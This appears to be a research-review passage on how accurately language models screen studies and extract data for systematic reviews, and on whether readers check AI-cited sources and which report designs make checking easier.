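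Two of the tests above partly guard against models remembering the answers from their training data. In the test of 515 prompts, the four reviews came out after the models' training data ended, and average sensitivity was only 83.6%. But those models were also weaker, so the low score doesn't show that memory raised the scores in other tests. The other test used five reviews, two of them unfinished, and Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in all five. The unfinished reviews had no published list of included studies, so a model can reach 90% without having seen one.

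Researchers can also leak the answers by rewording a prompt until it works on the records they later use as the test. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies published up to December 2025, which contained 440 separate tests. In 439 of those tests (99.8%), the researchers did not report fixing the test set before they tuned the prompt. Some may have done so without mentioning it, but a reader can't tell which. The living review is a better model because its team tuned the prompt on 1,045 records and measured its performance on the rest.

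### How accurately do models extract data?

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test. In six ongoing reviews, one group extracted data as usual, while in the other a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data first and a person checked it. Adjudicators compared the two without knowing which method had produced each answer. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the reference standard "enhanced human data extraction".

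| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the data found) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The test covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, or about 148 items per study. At these rates, each study would have about 13 wrong or missing items with Claude and 16 without it, and about four major errors either way. The two-point gain in accuracy is less certain than the published margins of error suggest, because they seem to have been calculated as if items from the same paper were independent.

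In other tests, AI data extraction ranged from clearly better than people to clearly inadequate. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, GPT-4o was 72.6% accurate on the reviews used for development but 96.3% accurate on an outside set, and o3 was 75.3% accurate on later reviews. The same software can therefore look unusable or excellent depending on the papers and the fields.

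Simple fields, such as the country or the number of participants, are usually easier for AI to extract than outcome numbers. The GPT-4o and o3 study found that text fields were usable with human input but numbers were "still inadequate". *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that agreement with human extraction in two reviews was 95% and 91% for study characteristics, compared with 91% and 89% overall.

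Outcome numbers are harder to extract because a paper may report several versions of each. The extractor has to pick the right group, date and type of analysis, as with the 4-point and 9-point drops in the walking example. The extractor also has to distinguish the standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ, from the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of their average. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so entering it as the standard deviation gives the study about 100 times too much weight in a simple meta-analysis.

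*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* found an exception in health economics and outcomes research (HEOR). Accuracy was lowest for study characteristics, at 63%, and highest for the use of health services, at 84%. The kind of error also differed by type of data. For patient characteristics, 18% of the items were missing and 9% were wrong, while for costs, 25% were wrong. Wrong values are harder for a reviewer to spot than missing ones, which leave an empty cell.

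Omissions were also the main problem in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, which tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini on trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The models extracted mostly correct information but left out key information. Gartlehner and colleagues found that missed items were the most common error in both groups, even after a human check. A checker who only confirms the filled cells will therefore miss most of the errors.

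These results could also be inflated if the models had trained on the articles used to test them. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* could not rule this out for the open-access articles in its test.

### What it takes to validate a model

Before relying on a model, a team might want 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of relevant studies. The exact version of the rule of three then requires the model to find all of 59 relevant studies, because a model that finds 95% of relevant studies has just under a 5% chance of finding all 59 (0.95⁵⁹). If 2% of records are relevant, people have to screen about 2,950 records (59 / 0.02) to find those 59. If the model misses one, the team needs a total of 93 relevant studies with no second miss, or about 4,650 records.

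The table shows how much reading remains when people screen 2,950 records themselves and then read only the records the model keeps from the rest. It assumes the 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity from the earlier example.

| Records in the search | Records people read | Reading avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,961 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 3,391 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 4,466 | 55% |
| 50,000 | 13,066 | 74% |

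Good models will often fail this test. A model with a true sensitivity of 96.7%, otto-SR's measured rate, has only a 14% chance of finding all 59 studies. Even a model with 99% sensitivity fails 45% of the time. A perfect score on a few studies is also weak evidence of high sensitivity. One of the five reviews used to test Llama 3.1 had only 20 eligible studies, and a model that found all 20 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 86%.

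A team that cares only about its own review can check a smaller sample, because the number of relevant studies is limited. If 3,000 records include 60 relevant ones, a sensitivity below 95% means that the model misses at least four. By the formula used earlier for spot checks, the team can be 95% sure that the sensitivity is at least 95% if the model misses none of 31 relevant studies, and finding that many takes a sample of about 1,550 records. But many reviews include far fewer studies. The 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR repeated originally had 64 eligible studies in total, about five each. With five, a single miss lowers the sensitivity to 80%, and a team would have to screen 95% of the records by hand to be 95% sure that the model misses none.

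Each review needs its own validation because sensitivity varies too much between reviews. The best combinations of model and prompt found all the relevant studies in some of the 23 Cochrane reviews but only 75.6% in at least one. Abstracts in one field may state the study design and the patients' age, while those in another may omit them. Some criteria also take more judgement to apply, such as "intervention with a community component" compared with "randomised trial in adults".

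Changing the prompt has a similar effect. Across the 515 prompts, four reviews and different models, sensitivity had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Adding the review's selection criteria to the prompt improved the balance between sensitivity and precision, but prompts with less information about the review found more of the relevant studies. A small change in wording can therefore leave the team with fewer papers to read but more relevant studies missed, without the team noticing. A new version of the model can have the same effect, so the validation applies only to the topic, prompt and model that were tested.

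### Second reviewer, first filter or first draft

A model that reads every record alongside one person is much safer than one that decides which records people see. Suppose each person finds 85% of relevant studies and wrongly keeps 2% of the others, while the model has the same 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity as before. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results for 10,000 records with 200 relevant ones are:

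| Workflow | Relevant studies kept | Abstracts people read |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, and a third settles disagreements | 93.9% | about 20,400 |
| One person and the model, and a second person settles disagreements | 96.5% | about 12,100 |
| The model filters first, then two people and a third screen what it keeps | 89.2% | about 4,400 |

With the model as second reviewer, people read 40% less and lose fewer studies than with two human reviewers. Using it as a first filter saves nearly 80% of the reading, but any study it excludes is lost to the review. Real results would be somewhat worse in the first two workflows, because a badly written abstract can mislead every reviewer. A more cautious option is to add the model to the usual two human reviewers, as Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) did with GPT-5 for full-text screening in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*.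 This can catch studies that both people missed, but it doesn't reduce their reading.

Adding a second model is cheaper than adding a person, but it may not find many more studies. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), having a second model review the first one's decisions made the models' confidence scores much more accurate but improved sensitivity only modestly. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes accepting a decision only if three models agree. People then check the records on which the models disagree, but a relevant study that all three reject is still missed.

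For data extraction, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that one person and one AI tool extract separately, and a second person compares the results. They tested ChatGPT and Elicit, an AI research assistant, against data extracted by two people, and both tools scored about 90%. Seven items, 4% of the data, were invented. Someone who has already extracted the same field is well placed to catch such errors.

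The quicker method is to have the AI extract first and a person check each value against the passage it came from. Four studies timed some version of this:

| Study | People alone | With AI and a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, 63 studies | – | Median of 41 minutes less per study |
| Customised ChatGPT, two reviews | About 36 minutes per study | Under 14 minutes |
| Randomised crossover trial, infectious diseases | 34.5 minutes per task | 27.5 minutes |
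| LEADS, two researchers | 114 seconds per task | 83 seconds |

The randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, has the strongest design but was too small to settle the question. The confidence interval for the time difference runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, and accuracy was 100% in both groups, but only 20 items were extracted. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot of LEADS, a model built for medical literature, in which accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The two researchers in the pilot timed themselves, and said the AI's answers contained mistakes but helped them find the right place in the paper. Gartlehner and colleagues also had trouble tracking time consistently.

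The customised ChatGPT needed 27 seconds per study, and human review took the rest of the 14 minutes. A busy team will therefore be strongly tempted to skip the review, and a reviewer in a hurry is likely to only glance at the number to see whether it looks plausible.

### The RAISE guidance

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence have adopted the shared RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) guidance. Under their position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), authors are accountable for a review's content, methods and findings whether or not they used AI. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and they must report its use and keep it under human oversight.

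RAISE began as a single paper in September 2024 and became three in summer 2025, one on recommendations for practice, one on building and evaluating tools, and one on choosing and using them. By April 2026 the team had updated the papers twice and submitted them to *Research Synthesis Methods*, according to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The four organisations already apply the guidance, but it is still changing, and in their statement they tell authors to use the latest version.

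The third paper rates uses of AI on a five-step scale from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". According to Cochrane, authors may use AI agents such as Undermind and Elicit to get a first sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. Text drafted by a language model needs a full human check. Thomas and Hair put AI screening, extraction and quality assessment in the category that "requires validation within the review", so the team must test the tool on its own records.

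For a review with five eligible studies, that test would take almost as much work as screening by hand, given the arithmetic above. In *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, Flemyng (2026) says review authors can either validate a language model in their review or have people verify its output. For small reviews, people will mostly have to verify the output. Flemyng also advises against tools whose only evidence comes from their developers, and acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for "good enough".

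Cochrane is running a study called CESAR to find out whether AI can be trusted with tasks such as screening and data extraction. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. Teams updating Cochrane reviews will do each task both by the usual method and with AI. The researchers will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the answers change, and they can replace a tool that does badly. For the first round, which covers 10 to 15 updates, they chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions. Cochrane expects results in late 2026. Gartlehner discloses in the paper that RTI International, one of his employers, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge.

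The study drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80% or the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. This test is much easier to pass than finding 59 out of 59 relevant studies. A tool that found 17 of 20 would stay, because its sensitivity is 85% and its interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The rule removes only clearly bad tools, so passing it doesn't show that a tool is safe to use alone.

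The rule for extraction is stricter. Flemyng gives the minimum sensitivity as 92%, and Gartlehner's slides give it as 90%. In the 2025 study by Gartlehner and colleagues, both the AI-assisted method (89.4%) and the people working without AI (86.5%) would fail by either figure.

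## Do readers check, and what makes a report easier to check?

Most people who read an AI answer, unlike lawyers and systematic reviewers, have no professional duty to check its sources, and few of them open the ones it cites. Citations still tend to raise their trust in the answer.

### How often do readers open a source?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing records from March 2025 for a representative panel of 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and places above the search results. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on a source it cited. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to these pages, against 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

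The 1% may be slightly low because the researchers looked only at the next page each person visited and compared it with the first three sources in the Overview. They also collected the search pages in April, when some Overviews may have cited different sources from those the panel had seen. Many everyday searches don't need checking, so the rate is weak evidence of how often readers of a long report check its sources.

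Readers of research reports open sources more often, but still rarely. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), Haddad, Bareket and colleagues studied logs from the research assistant Asta from February to August 2025. Readers followed a link to at least one cited paper in 5.5% of the reports a language model had rated high quality and 3.8% of those it had rated low quality. Readers looking mainly for errors would probably have opened more papers from the weaker reports, so many of the clicks may reflect interest in a paper rather than doubt about a claim.

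Asta's readers can also check a claim without leaving the report, because clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper. Users opened these cards 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. Haddad and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn to verify claims with experience, though users may have opened the cards for other reasons.

### Do citations raise trust?

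*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment run with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the software cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. The citations were either results of a Google search for the answer's content or random links from other people's questions.

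Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less.

The results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. The gain with random citations is only 0.13 points, and its standard error is about 0.11, based on a rough calculation from the number of answers and the spread of ratings. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as independent, so even the effect of relevant citations is less certain than it looks.

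Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. A "check" only meant moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have read the page.

People who checked an answer tended to trust it less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have been disappointed by the linked source, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Checking had no detectable effect on their trust in later answers, even when the link was random, so one irrelevant source apparently didn't make people suspicious of the system.

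The number of citations seems to matter more when people compare whole literature reviews. *OmniScientist* (2025) analysed votes on ScienceArena, a platform where people choose between answers, and found that voters consistently preferred reviews with more citations. More selective reviews often lost despite the merits of their analysis. Developers who use such votes to improve their systems therefore have a reason to add citations, and a checker then has more claim-source pairs to read.

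In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made participants rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Explanations from the model made them rely more on both.

### Teaching students to check

*Adding a simple log to in-text citations to strengthen information literacy* (Tamas and Kamminga, 2026) describes a course at Wageningen University in the Netherlands in which students checked citations as part of a research proposal worth half of the course grade. Tamas and Kamminga's teaching material divides checking into four stages. Students confirm that the source exists and can be retrieved, find content in it that supports or contradicts the claim, judge whether the source's own evidence justifies that content, and decide whether the content applies in the new setting.

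The students had to document only the second stage. They submitted their source files and a spreadsheet that paired each quotation from their report with a source file and a supporting statement from that file. If a statement wasn't in the source, or the source directly contradicted the claim, the students had to fix the report and resubmit it.

All 32 groups (120 master's students) submitted logs that showed substantial work with the literature, but only 12 named their files correctly and only 14 used the required spreadsheet format. Many of the PDFs were unreadable, and some students cited figures or tables, which the teachers' checking script couldn't handle reliably. Someone marking these logs would have to check much of the work by hand.

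The project shows that a class can do this work, but not that it improves students' citations. Tamas and Kamminga had no comparison group and didn't measure whether students made fewer errors or kept checking sources afterwards. They suggest that the log may also discourage casual misuse of AI, and some students thought it made the assignment fairer for that reason. An AI agent that can open papers could probably fill in the log, so a completed one is weak evidence that a student read the sources.

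### Which steps can a report's design shorten?

The log moves some of the work from the reader to the writer, who should already have the source open. An AI system can do the same by supplying the passage behind each claim. In the earlier example, judging the claim-source pairs took up half of the 20-hour check, so designs that shorten this step can save the most time.

| Design | What it shortens | What the reader still has to do |
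|---|---|---|
| A verbatim quotation with its page or section | Finding the passage | Confirm that the quotation is genuine and supports the claim in context |
| A link to the exact passage | Opening the source and finding the passage | Judge whether the passage supports the claim |
| One citation per claim | Working out which source belongs to which claim | Open the source, find the passage and judge it |
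| A table of evidence | Comparing studies | Check the entries and look for missing studies |
| Marks on claims the system inferred | Searching the cited sources for support that isn't there | Judge the inference or search for evidence |
| Citations only to pages the system opened | The existence check | Judge whether each page supports its claim |

Models can invent quotations, as the court cases showed, but software can search the source for the exact words. This works best when the quotation comes from running text. A number in a table means little without its row and column headings, and extracting text from a PDF may separate the number from those headings.

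One citation directly after each claim works when the claim rests on a single finding, but limiting every claim to one citation would leave out most of the evidence for claims that "most studies find" an effect.

A table of evidence suits such claims better. For the invented sentence about walking and blood pressure, the table could list each trial's participants, their medication and the change in their blood pressure. If the system filled in the table correctly, a reader could see at once that the 9-point drop applied only to people on medication, though the table would still omit any trial the system hadn't found.

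When Asta has no relevant passage for a statement, it labels the statement "LLM memory". *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* found these labels mainly in the first of two sets of reports and almost none in the second. Asta may have found evidence for more of its claims in the second set, or it may have labelled fewer of the unsupported ones. Readers can rely on the absence of a label only if someone has tested how many unsupported claims Asta fails to label.

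Software can easily limit citations to pages the system opened by comparing the reference list with its own records. But this does little to help citations pass the support check. About one in eight of AI-Q's citations failed that check even after Hirsch and colleagues had removed the addresses AI-Q never retrieved.

### Do these aids save time or catch errors?

Links to exact passages can do both, but how much they help depends on the task. In *Traceable Text* (2024), Kambhamettu, Flores and Head tested AI summaries of medical notes with the original note alongside. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Each participant answered some questions with the links and some without. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as right only if the participant selected all the correct options and no others.

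| Experiment | People | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries with errors | 20 | 12.5% correct, 2.9 minutes per question | 70% correct, 1.8 minutes |
| Medical summaries that experts had verified | The same 20 | 75% correct | 90% correct (could be chance) |
| Basketball summaries checked against statistics | 60 | – | 20% less time, no change in errors found |

The first result corresponds to about 5 correct answers out of 40 without links and 28 with them. The gain is too large to be chance, but Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the questions to be tricky and to depend on the errors in the summaries. The links would probably make less difference to someone who already compares every sentence with the note.

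The basketball experiment in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) is closer to that situation. Participants had to decide whether a summary contained a number that didn't match a table of game statistics. Moving the mouse over a number showed where it came from. People could find every number without this feature, so it saved them time but didn't give them new information.

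If the same proportional savings applied to the 10 hours of judging in the example, passage links would save between 2 hours and 3 hours 50 minutes, reducing the total from about 20 hours to between 16 and 18. The saving could be larger for research papers, which are much longer than the medical notes (typically about 300 words). But the saving also depends on the links being correct. Of 159 links that experts reviewed in the medical summaries, 129 were completely correct, 18 had slight differences in meaning and 12 were wrong.

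Long passages can also make a report harder to check. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged passages that software had selected as evidence for a model's answers. Long passages were hard to interpret even when they contained nothing superfluous. When a passage was missing or inadequate, people often went back to searching the document for keywords.

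Giving people more detail about the evidence doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. In one version of the software, clicking a highlighted part of an answer showed the exact source text. The other version, PaperTrail, split the answer into claims, matched each with evidence, and showed which claims lacked support and which of the papers' claims the answer had left out.

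PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed no more of the text and found PaperTrail harder to use. The study measured how much people edited, not whether they removed errors, so a few good corrections would have barely changed the result. Participants aimed to finish each task in about 20 minutes, which left little time to act on their doubts. Both versions gave access to the source text, so the experiment shows what claim matching adds to quotations, but not whether quotations themselves help.

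### Can aids make people less careful?

People who use an aid instead of reading the whole source may not notice what the aid leaves out. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that links could make reading shallower and that a wrong link could make a false claim look supported.

In some experiments, people became too trusting. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models highlighted the facts from the question that they used in their answers. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to make people believe wrong ones. In the basketball experiment, participants felt 5% more confident with the links even though they didn't find more errors.

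Readers seem more likely to be misled when an aid gives them an argument for an answer than when it shows them evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) asked people to judge claims with ChatGPT's explanation, with retrieved passages or with no help. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who saw it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those with retrieved passages and 49% for those without help. The results for the medical summaries also suggest this, since links to the source greatly improved people's answers when the summary was wrong.

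A genuine but selective quotation could still mislead readers. Participants in the medical and basketball experiments had the whole source in front of them, but a reader of a research report may see only the excerpt. In the walking example, a report could quote "a reduction of 9 points" without the row heading about medication, and the claim would be wrong even though the quotation matched the source. Showing the surrounding paragraph or the table's headings would expose this error, but it would make the passage longer. For the claims a report depends on most, the reader should still open the full source and look for results that the quotation omits.
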